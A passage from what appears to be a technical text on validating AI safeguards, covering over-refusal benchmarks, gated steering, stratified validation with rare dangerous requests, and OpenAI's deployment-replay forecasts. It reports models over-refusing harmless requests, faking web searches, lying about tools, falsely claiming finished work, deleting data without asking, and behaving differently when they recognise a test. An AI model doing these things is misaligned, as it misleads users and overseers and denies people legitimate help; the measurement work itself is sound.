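Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that look harmful but aren't. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts of ten types that contain words or subjects associated with harm. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, which help identify models that do well on the safe ones by answering everything. Kim and Kim illustrate the difference between safe and unsafe prompts with the questions "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a house?" OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, is a larger collection of automatically generated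 prompts that seem toxic but are harmless.

Refusal rates on these sets differ from those in real use, because few everyday requests lie so close to the boundary. Suppose one harmless request in 200 resembled XSTest's safe prompts. A model that refused 74% of such requests would wrongly refuse about 0.4% of all harmless requests for this reason. A sample of 200 general harmless prompts would contain about one of this kind, too few to reveal the problem.

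Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, compared over-refusal on the two kinds of harmless prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on safe answers to jailbreak prompts that had sometimes drawn harmful answers from it. The tests included new jailbreaks, plain harmless prompts and two sets of lookalikes, which are harmless requests written with role-play and other jailbreak framings.

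| Fine-tuning data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts (control) | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks and lookalikes, half each | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |

The version trained only on jailbreaks is the best if we test only on jailbreaks, but it refuses over 80% of harmless lookalikes. Testing on plain prompts detects some of this over-refusal, but it rose more than twice as much on the lookalikes. Tests on plain prompts can miss a smaller change completely. The control version refused 8 to 10 points more of the lookalikes but only 0.2 points more of the plain prompts. Adding lookalikes with helpful answers to the jailbreak training reduced over-refusal considerably, but three more jailbreaks per hundred succeeded.

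In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) aimed to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. Fine-tuning on political refusals alone cut unsafe answers on three general safety tests from 26.3% to 0.14%, the lowest rate of any version, but raised refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 2% to 74%.

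To test the boundary between harmful and harmless political requests, López-Ávila and colleagues turned harmful prompts into 1,539 pairs, each with a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. Over-refusal on the harmless requests reached 49% when the training data had no boundary examples of this kind, but was between 3% and 8% when the data included about 5,000 harmless ones.

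In a closely matched comparison, adding these examples cut over-refusal at the boundary from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful request in each pair fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Over the 1,539 pairs, that is about 443 fewer false refusals and 64 more misses. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the trade would be worthwhile unless a miss was more than about seven times as bad as a false refusal. The gain may be smaller on questions from real users, because the same generator produced the training and test pairs. López-Ávila and colleagues had not finished checking the two sets for near-duplicates.

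### Interventions that act only when a detector fires

Another way to spare harmless requests is to steer the model only when a detector, called a *gate*, flags the prompt. Like an external filter, the gate has a threshold, but it turns on steering instead of blocking the request.

A good gate prevents nearly all of an intervention's side effects on ordinary requests, so stronger settings score the same as weaker ones on a typical sample, rather than worse. Suppose a gate wrongly fires on one harmless request in 10,000. In a sample of 1,000 harmless requests, it has a 90% chance of never firing. If it never fires, every strength gets the same score as no intervention. The sample then can't help choose the strength, and a rule that prefers the smallest setting would leave the intervention off, as the rule in *PRISM* did for two Qwen models.

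The developer can instead choose the steering strength using harmful prompts, but only if the gate works. If the gate fires too rarely, many harmful prompts go unsteered, however strong the steering is. If it fires too often, harmless prompts are steered at a strength chosen for harmful ones.

Both failures occurred when Kasliwal and colleagues tested Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), a gated version of refusal steering. On crime prompts, the gate worked well for Llama-3.1-8B, cutting over-refusal from 25.0% to 1.8% while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 84.6% to 81.8%. But for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, results were identical with and without the gate, including 48.6% over-refusal, as if the gate fired on every prompt. For Llama-3.2-3B on sexual content, the gated model refused only 9.8% of harmful prompts.

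CAST sets its threshold by searching for the value that best separates harmful from harmless examples. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares CAST with a gate whose threshold is fixed in advance. This gate scores how closely a model's activations align with the refusal direction, from −1 to 1, and fires when the average score over all layers is above zero. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails (a set of harmful prompts), XSTest's safe prompts and GSM8K (school maths problems).

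| Gate | Harmful prompts refused | XSTest safe prompts answered | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.9% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| Tuned on data (CAST) | 83.2% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed at zero | 73.8% | 93.6% | 74.3% |

The tuned gate looks best on harmful prompts and has only a modest downside on XSTest. But it also fired on many maths problems, which were not among the examples used to set it, and Qwen2.5-7B's maths score fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. Testing on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones is therefore not enough to catch an intervention that is too strong. In this case, a few dozen ordinary maths questions would have revealed the problem.

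The fixed gate preserved the maths scores, but it fired on only 76.5% of harmful prompts and hardly changed how many the model refused. Kwon and colleagues mainly wanted refusals to come with safe alternatives, and the share of answers that offered one rose from 22% to 61%. The two gates also rely on different signals, so the comparison doesn't show that fixed thresholds are better in general.

Tuning on data can work well when the data cover the conditions of use. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a gate for models that control robots. It adds up how strongly dangerous concepts, such as gasoline, appear in the model's activations, and weakens them if the total passes a threshold. In their sweep, low thresholds interfered with ordinary tasks and high ones let more harm through, so they chose 0.85. In one test, the success rate of harmful instructions fell from 84.7% to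 7.8%, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 78.6% to 75.8%. They appear to have chosen the threshold on the benchmarks they report, which would make these results look better than they should. With the same threshold but concepts taken from a different benchmark, harmful instructions succeeded 27.6% of the time, compared with 10.9% when the concepts came from the test benchmark.

A threshold fixed in advance also needs checking. Kwon and colleagues tried four alternatives to zero, and zero gave the highest accuracy for both Llama and Qwen. But lowering the threshold by 0.1 cut the share of Qwen's gate activations that were on harmful prompts from 99% to 41%. Even at zero, Llama's gate fired on about 2% of the harmless test prompts, judging by the published figures. Where harmful requests are very rare, most of the prompts that trigger steering will be harmless, so the steering has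 to be mild enough to leave those answers useful.

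## Adding rare cases to the validation set and weighting them

A developer can deliberately collect rare cases for the validation set instead of waiting for a typical sample to contain them. A few dozen dangerous requests would show that the refusal filter is worth having, just as a few dozen maths questions would have shown that the gate was badly tuned. But the added cases make up a much larger share of the validation set than of real use, and a developer who doesn't correct for this may choose a setting that is too strong.

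### Sampling ordinary and rare cases separately

*Stratified validation* divides cases into groups, called strata, before sampling. The developer draws a separate sample from each stratum, averages the losses within it, and combines the averages using the strata's true shares. With ordinary and dangerous requests as the two strata, the estimate is:

estimated loss = (1 − π) × average loss on the ordinary sample + π × average loss on the dangerous sample

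Adding dangerous requests makes their average more precise without giving them more weight.

In the earlier refusal filter example, π is 1/2,000 and a missed dangerous request is as bad as 100 false refusals. To compare strength 2 with no filter, let d be the loss on a request with the filter off minus the loss at strength 2.

- On an ordinary request, d is −1 if strength 2 wrongly refuses it, which happens 1% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average is −0.01 and the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995.
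- On a dangerous request, d is 100 if strength 2 blocks it, which happens 90% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average is 90 and the standard deviation is 100 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30.

The true difference is 0.0005 × 90 − 0.9995 × 0.01, or 0.035 per request in favour of strength 2. A random sample of 1,000 requests contains 0.5 dangerous requests on average. The standard deviation of d over all requests is 2.12, nearly all of it due to the dangerous ones, so the standard error of the measured difference is 2.12/√1,000, or 0.067, which is almost twice the true difference.

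For a stratified sample, write W for a stratum's true share, S for the standard deviation of d within it, and n for the number of cases sampled from it. The variance of the estimated difference is the sum of W²S²/n over the strata. With 870 ordinary requests and 130 dangerous ones:

(0.9995 × 0.0995)²/870 + (0.0005 × 30)²/130 ≈ 0.0000114 + 0.0000017 = 0.0000131

The standard error is the square root of this variance. It is 0.0036, about a tenth of the true difference. A random sample would need about 344,000 requests to be as precise.

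Choosing between strengths 1 and 2 is harder, because the true difference is only 0.007. If strength 2 refuses everything that strength 1 refuses, the standard error of this comparison is also about 0.0036. The developer would then pick strength 2, the best setting, about 97% of the time, compared with 14% of the time with random samples of the same size.

These results depend on applying the weights. If the developer averages the losses over all 1,000 requests without weighting them, dangerous requests count for 13% of the average instead of 0.05%. Strength 3, which wrongly refuses 4% of ordinary requests, then looks much better than strength 2, with an average loss of 0.42 compared with 1.31. But its true loss is 0.041, nearly three times that of strength 2.

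### How to divide the labels

The figure of 130 comes from Neyman allocation. For a fixed total number of cases, the variance of the estimate is lowest when the number sampled from each stratum is proportional to W·S, where W is the stratum's share of requests and S is the standard deviation of its losses. Adding one case to a stratum that already has n lowers the variance by roughly W²S²/n², and the best allocation makes this reduction equal in every stratum. W·S is 0.0994 for ordinary requests and 0.015 for dangerous ones, so dangerous requests should get 0.015/0.1144, or 13%, of the labels.

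The exact number matters little, as the comparison of strength 2 with no filter shows:

| Dangerous requests | Ordinary requests | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 (random sampling) | About 999.5 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.0046 |
| 130 | 870 | 0.0036 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.0045 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 20 dangerous requests. After that, the main source of error is the false-refusal rate, which only ordinary requests can measure. A developer who fills half the set with dangerous requests learns less about the overall trade-off than one who includes only 130.

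Dangerous requests usually cost more to collect. When costs differ, the best sample size for each group is proportional to W·S divided by the square root of the cost per case. If a realistic dangerous request costs as much as 25 ordinary ones, the budget for 1,000 ordinary requests would best cover about 570 ordinary and 17 dangerous ones. This gives a standard error of 0.0055, which is still far better than with random sampling.

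The spreads also depend on which settings the developer compares. For strength 2 against strength 1, the rule gives about 205 labels to dangerous requests. Developers can estimate the spreads from a small pilot sample, but the estimates can be wrong. If the pilot includes ten dangerous requests, strength 2 has a 35% chance of blocking all of them. The measured spread would then be zero, and the rule would assign no further labels to the dangerous stratum. A developer should therefore set a minimum number of labels for each stratum.

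### Two assumptions behind the standard error

The standard error of 0.0036 assumes that the developer knows π and that the added dangerous requests resemble real ones. If either assumption is wrong, the estimate will be biased, and a larger set will reduce the standard error but not the bias.

Strength 2 is better than no filter if more than about one request in 9,000 is dangerous, so choosing it over no filter is still correct even with a large error in π. It is better than strength 1 only if more than about one request in 3,750 is dangerous. A developer who believes the figure is one in 2,000 when it is one in 4,000 will choose strength 2, although strength 1 is slightly better.

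Estimating π can take far more labels than the validation set itself. For a standard error of 10% of π, the developer needs to find about 100 dangerous requests, which means labelling about 200,000 randomly sampled requests. Stratified validation therefore moves much of the labelling that rare cases require to a separate task. It still saves work, because the developer may only need to know whether π is above or below a break-even point such as one in 3,750.

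The second assumption can also be checked against break-even points. Strength 2 prevents 90% of the harm in the added cases, but it would still beat no filter if it prevented only 20% of the harm in real use. To beat strength 1, it has to prevent at least 16 percentage points more of the real harm than strength 1 does. The difference is 30 points in the added cases, so the choice would change if the difference in real use were about half as large.

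### Weighting cases by how common they are

In the set of 870 ordinary and 130 dangerous requests, the stratified estimate gives each dangerous request a weight of 0.0005/0.13, or about 0.004, and each ordinary one a weight of 0.9995/0.87, or about 1.15. Each weight is that type's share of requests in use divided by its share of the set. *Importance weighting* applies the same idea to individual cases, so it also works when cases vary continuously rather than falling into a few groups.

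Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, built this into cross-validation, a method that divides the data into several parts, trains on all but one, scores the result on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Their version multiplies the loss on each held-out case x by a *density ratio*:

weight(x) = p_use(x) / p_data(x)

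Here p_use(x) is how densely cases like x occur in use, and p_data(x) is how densely they occur in the data. The method works because averaging over the data multiplies each weighted loss by p_data(x), which cancels the denominator of the weight and leaves an average over the cases in use. The proof holds for any loss function and learning method. It assumes that the ratio p_use(x)/p_data(x) is finite and known, and that only the mix of cases changes, so the same input has the same distribution of correct answers in both settings.

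In one test, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to noisy points on a curve. The 150 training points were centred on x = 1, but the line had to predict values around x = 2, where training points were scarce. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how strongly the fit favoured training points typical of the test region. Ordinary cross-validation measures error mostly where the training data lie, so it gives little reason to raise this setting. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with settings chosen by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with settings chosen by importance-weighted cross-validation. Choosing settings by the test error itself gave 0.069. The results were only slightly worse when the researchers had to estimate the densities, but this problem had a single input. Estimating how common a particular kind of chatbot request is would be much harder.

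Importance weighting can't make up for the lack of rare cases in a typical sample. If the sample comes from the same traffic that the filter will face, every weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing. If the developer instead expects dangerous requests to become ten times more common, each one in the sample should get a weight of about 10, but most samples of 1,000 contain none. The weighted estimate of the difference between strength 2 and no filter would be right on average, but its standard error would be 0.67, larger than the true difference of 0.44.

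If a kind of case never occurs in the data source, such as a beta test that excluded a whole group of users, p_data(x) is zero for those cases and the ratio is infinite. The estimate then omits them even on average. Sugiyama and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to regions with a small but nonzero number of training samples.

The same limit applies when weights guide the training of a model. In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, Jain, Suggala and Shenoy trained image classifiers by adjusting the weights of training images to improve the score on a validation set. They compared validation sets of easy, random and hard images, rating difficulty by how confidently a first model had preferred the right label. Hard validation images gave the highest test accuracy and easy ones the lowest. The paper's supporting proof relies on the fact that weights can turn one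 mix of cases into another only if the first contains everything in the second. The experiment supports collecting hard cases, but because the researchers used those cases to guide training, it doesn't show that a developer should choose a safeguard's strength on hard cases alone.

### Why a large sample can still be too small

Cross-validation can also be restricted to extreme cases. In *Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis*, Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier that matters only when its input is unusually large, for example among the top 1% of cases. They proved that if a share α of a sample's n cases are extreme, the error of the cross-validated estimate is at most of order 1/√(nα). Precision therefore depends on the number of extreme cases, nα, rather than on the size of the whole sample.

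A validation set of 20,000 cases, 1% of them extreme, gives the precision a developer would expect from 200 cases. Leaving out constants, the sampling error is 1/√200, or about 0.07, rather than 1/√20,000, or about 0.007. If one in 2,000 requests is dangerous, a typical sample would need about two million requests to include 1,000 dangerous ones.

The proof needed new work because the obvious approach, dividing an ordinary error bound by α to focus on extreme cases, gives too loose a bound. The ordinary bound shrinks like 1/√n, so dividing it by α gives 1/(α√n). In the example that is 0.7, which is nearly useless for an error rate between 0 and 1. If the number of extreme cases grows only as fast as √n, this bound doesn't shrink as the developer collects more data.

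Simulations matched the 1/√(nα) rate when the task was to estimate an error rate. The match was weaker when Aghbalou and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a penalty weight, a task closer to choosing a safeguard's strength. With 500 to 1,000 extreme cases, the loss from a poor choice fell faster than the formula predicts, and with fewer than 500 it fell more slowly. The bound also contains unknown constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many cases are enough. Trying more candidate settings loosens the bound only slightly, because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

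A developer short of extreme cases could loosen the definition of "extreme", for instance by taking the top 5% instead of the top 1%. This gives five times as many cases, but it helps only if the safeguard performs about as well on moderately extreme cases as on the worst ones. For some standard distributions with many extreme values, the bias this introduces is small. It may not be small for dangerous requests, because the worst ones may come from more skilful people who disguise them better.

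### Where rare cases come from

Logs of real use seem the best source of rare cases, because real people produced the requests. A developer has to search the logs for dangerous exchanges, and the search method can determine the measured miss rate. In the earlier bell-curve example, the filter blocks anything that scores above 2.75 and misses 11% of harmful exchanges. If reviewers read only exchanges that score above 3, the filter will block every harmful one they find, so the measured miss rate will be zero.

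The developer can correct for this by also reviewing some low-scoring exchanges, chosen at random with known probabilities. If reviewers read every exchange that scores above 3 and one in 1,000 of the rest, a harmful exchange from the second group gets a weight of 1,000. The developer then knows the exact ratio needed for importance weighting, and the same review gives an estimate of π. However, when reviewers find only one or two harmful exchanges among the low scores, the large weights make both the importance-weighted estimate and the estimate of π noisy.

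Past incidents have the reverse problem, because they are usually cases that the safeguard in use failed to stop. The current setting has by definition missed all of these cases, so a stronger setting cannot do worse when a developer compares the two on them. Incidents are also recorded only if somebody notices them, which favours severe and visible harm. A record can also lack the most important kind of incident altogether, as Uber's did before the Tempe crash.

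Both logs and incidents can contain many cases from one source. One customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations on Anthropic's service. Those cases could fill a whole validation set, and a filter tuned on it would learn how to stop that one customer. Limiting the number of cases sampled from each account avoids this, but the developer then has to decide whether to measure the true shares by accounts, requests or harm.

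Experts can write cases that nobody has yet seen in use, such as detailed questions about an unfamiliar weapon. They can also vary one feature at a time, which helps find where a filter starts to act. But the requests they write are likely to state the danger more clearly than a real user would, and they cover only what the experts think of. A filter may therefore do better on these requests than in practice.

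Red-teaming produces disguised requests, but testers keep the attacks that work against the system they are testing. Their collection therefore overrepresents that system's weak points, and the attacks may be less effective against the next version. Adding such hard cases to the validation set can also favour a weaker filter. Suppose half of the 130 dangerous requests in the refusal example were attacks that get past the filter at every strength. The measured gap between strengths 1 and 2 in harm prevented would fall from 30 to 15 percentage points, just below the 16 points needed, and the developer would choose strength 1. Attacks that no available strength can stop should influence the choice only in proportion to their real share of dangerous requests.

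Developers can use simulation to repeat a dangerous event safely and vary its details, but every run shares the simulator's assumptions. Volvo's 20 simulated versions of the Tempe crash all assumed ideal sensors. Running 2,000 versions would have reduced the random error, but it would not have shown how dirt, glare or a late detection affects braking.

A language model can write enough synthetic cases to fill any stratum. These cases tend to share the model's vocabulary and style, which a filter may recognise if the same model also wrote the filter's training examples. As with the repeated scenarios in *PRISM*, a thousand paraphrases of 20 dangerous requests are closer to 20 independent cases than to 1,000, and the standard error should reflect that.

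A developer can check any of these sources against a small number of confirmed real cases. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the synthetic requests but only 18 of 30 real ones, or 60%. The real rate has a standard error of about nine points, so the 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With thirty real cases, the developer can detect a mismatch this large but would miss a difference of five or ten points. The developer also needs to find the real cases without relying on the filter.

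### Stress periods in financial regulation

Financial regulators face a similar shortage, because market crises are rare, and they have written a remedy into law. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and takes over the obligation if either side defaults. It collects a deposit, the *initial margin*, from each member to cover possible losses. If it sets margins from recent price movements alone, they will be low after a long calm period, and it will have to raise them sharply in a crisis, when members find it hardest to raise cash.

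The EU rules, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2013) as Delegated Regulation 153/2013, require every clearing house to base its estimates on at least the latest 12 months and to include periods of stress. Article 28 also requires at least one of three measures to limit sudden increases:

- a buffer of at least 25% on top of the calculated margin, which the clearing house can use up temporarily when margins are rising significantly
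- a weight of at least 25% for stressed observations
- a minimum margin based on price volatility over ten years

A clearing house can therefore comply without using the 25% weight. Unlike the weights in a stratified estimate, which equal each stratum's true share, the 25% minimum is the same however rare stress is, so it reflects a judgement that margins should stay fairly high in calm times.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2015) notes that clearing houses must also include price volatility from stressed conditions when they calculate *haircuts*, the discounts they apply to the value of members' collateral.

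The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which drafts these rules, pointed out in its *Review of RTS No 153/2013 with respect to procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023) that the regulation doesn't define a stressed observation for the 25% option or explain how to apply the weight. For the period to search for stressed observations, the regulation refers to an article that instead covers the time needed to close out a defaulting member's positions. Two clearing houses could therefore both apply a 25% weight and get very different margins.

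ESMA proposed that the clearing house collect extreme market movements from the past 30 years, or for as long as reliable data exist, and calculate a stress margin from them with its usual model. The final margin would be 75% of the ordinary margin plus 25% of the stress margin, and never less than the ordinary margin. If the ordinary margin is 100 in calm times and the stress margin is 200, members would pay 125. If the ordinary margin then rose to 180, they would pay 185, an increase of 48% instead of 80%.

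The proposal raised the same difficulties as a validation set for a chatbot. ESMA saw a risk that a clearing house would have too few stressed observations, but found it hard to set a minimum for firms with such different products. For contracts with a short history, or events such as a currency losing its peg, it asked clearing houses to consider hypothetical scenarios, though it admitted that these can be hard to translate into price movements. It also studied the cost of too much protection for the 25% buffer. Larger buffers reduced shortfalls but raised average margins, and at very high levels the added benefit began to shrink.

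ESMA has submitted the revision, according to an announcement on the financial news site Mondo Visione, but it needs the European Commission's approval to become law. A separate proposal, ESMA's *Draft RTS on Margin Transparency requirements* (2026), would require clearing houses to give members a tool that estimates their margins under current conditions and under at least five stress scenarios, two historical and three hypothetical. The tool would show each stress result separately, so members wouldn't first have to agree on how to weight them.

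The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international standard *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, covers banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. The models estimate *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, and banks must calibrate it to a period of stress. They choose the 12 months in which their current portfolio would have lost the most, searching a history that goes back at least to 2007.

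A bank under this rule can't get a low capital requirement just because the past year was calm. But the calculation doesn't account for how rarely a crisis year occurs, so it measures what the bank needs to survive a crisis and leaves out what the extra capital costs in ordinary years. Regulators have to weigh that cost when they write the rule. If a developer tuned a refusal filter only on its worst period, nobody would weigh the harm to users it wrongly refuses.

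## What ordinary traffic and challenge sets each predict

AI companies test new models on samples of ordinary conversations and on *challenge sets*, which are deliberately filled with difficult or dangerous cases. OpenAI has compared results from both kinds of test with the failure rates it later measured in production traffic. Its results are for whole models rather than different strengths of one safeguard, but a developer comparing strengths also has to predict how a changed system will behave once people use it.

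### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses before releasing a model. Researchers remove identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and pick user messages from them at random. The unreleased model replies to each message, seeing only the conversation up to that point. Another language model, the grader, labels each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies to measure how accurate the forecast was.

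The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and nine concerned the model's own conduct, such as inventing the results of a web search. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

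The same grader labels the simulated and real replies, so a close match shows that the simulation reproduces what the grader flags. If the grader misses some kind of harm, both rates will be too low, but the forecast will still look accurate.

### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual challenge set, a collection of production prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The challenge set covers nine types of disallowed content, so the three model changes gave 27 cases. In each case, both methods predicted whether the failure would become more or less common in production.

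| Actual change in production rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenge set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than the challenge set did, but neither method did much better than guessing on small ones. Three of the challenge set's six errors on large changes were ties, which the study counted as wrong. These ties occurred because the challenge set's failure rate for extremist content was 0.0% for every model, so it predicted no direction. Excluding extremist content, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 9 of 10 large changes, and the challenge set predicted 7.

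The 92% applies to cases that turned out to involve a large change. A developer can't identify those cases before release, so it would be more useful to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. In the published figures, the simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. It got the direction right in 10 of the 15 cases where it forecast a smaller change.

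For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues finalized their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the production results. The simulation and the challenge set each predicted seven of the nine directions of change correctly, but the simulation got all four large changes right, while the challenge set got only two. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

Even when a challenge set works as intended, its results can worsen while the model's failure rate in production improves. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of challenge prompts on which the model helped with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while such failures in production fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.1 may have done worse on the kinds of requests that had caused trouble before, but better on the far more numerous other requests.

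### Predicting the rate itself

A simulation can also forecast how often a failure will happen. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size would produce a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from the previous model's 11.0, but the actual rate was 35.2. The forecast for lying about tools was much closer, with a predicted rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000 and an actual rate of 207.

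To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and conversations matched those in production, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

On Williams and colleagues' preregistered accuracy measure, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Replaying conversations therefore helps most when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

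The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low for 8 of the 11 types of disallowed content, including by a factor of three for replies that encourage emotional dependence. A developer who used such forecasts to estimate how much harm gets past a safeguard would tend to choose too weak a setting.

### Failures too rare for a replay

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more examples than counting a known one. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They calculate that the search would probably have found anything that occurred in at least 0.003% of the conversations (about one in 35,000), assuming it notices every behaviour that appears at least ten times. In a retrospective test,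 a similar search of simulated conversations found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. But more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If each of them had just one conversation, that failure would happen at least 100 times a week.

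OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks with Astra and 73 with Sol. At those rates, 1,000 tasks would have produced about 0.6 and 1.3 flags on average, too few to tell the models apart. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. If the tasks were independent, zero flags in 54,218 would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000.

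### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations.

Replays of coding work are harder to disguise as real use, because another model has to simulate the files and tools. OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks in the Astra simulation, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This suggests that awareness of testing doesn't explain the difference, although a model may recognise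 a test without mentioning it.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, could take their place. Anthropic used the same collection to set its filter's false-positive budget. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 of the conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each, and measured how often 19 kinds of failure occurred. They then compared the results with production rates, each estimated from about 200,000 or more conversations.

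The WildChat rates roughly predicted production rates, with a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Production rates differed by factors of up to about 10,000, so forecasts this imprecise could still separate common failures from rare ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in production, although the conversations took place before such a model was available.

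In a comparison limited to three models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. The WildChat predictions were right 64% of the time about which of two models would fail less often.

The forecasts were worst for failures related to tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. For six such categories, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

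Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour. They had a language model judge the replies of 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well in dangerous ones, so ordinary traffic would help predict behaviour it doesn't directly measure. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse. If the second explanation is right, an overall score on a challenge set can hide how a model handles the most dangerous cases, much as average accuracy hid poor accuracy on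 blond men in CelebA.

### Hard tests for users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among about 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages. Finding 1,000 such messages would therefore take a random sample of about ten million, even with perfect detection.

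OpenAI therefore also tested the model on challenge sets, each with more than 1,000 conversations it had selected as likely to draw bad responses. The table shows how often responses on these sets fell short of OpenAI's standards before and after the update, alongside the reduction OpenAI estimated in production.

| Subject | Before, on challenge set | After, on challenge set | Reduction on challenge set | Estimated reduction in production |
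|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests and the production estimates both show that the model improved, but by different amounts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built such tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. The 73% therefore doesn't mean that the old model failed 73% of users with these symptoms.

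A test built from one model's failures exaggerates the next model's progress, as do tests built from past incidents and red-teaming attacks. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of difficult prompts, but their failures are unrelated. On a set of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. OpenAI's sets were less extreme, since the old model passed some of the cases, but the same effect could explain part of the larger reductions on the challenge sets.

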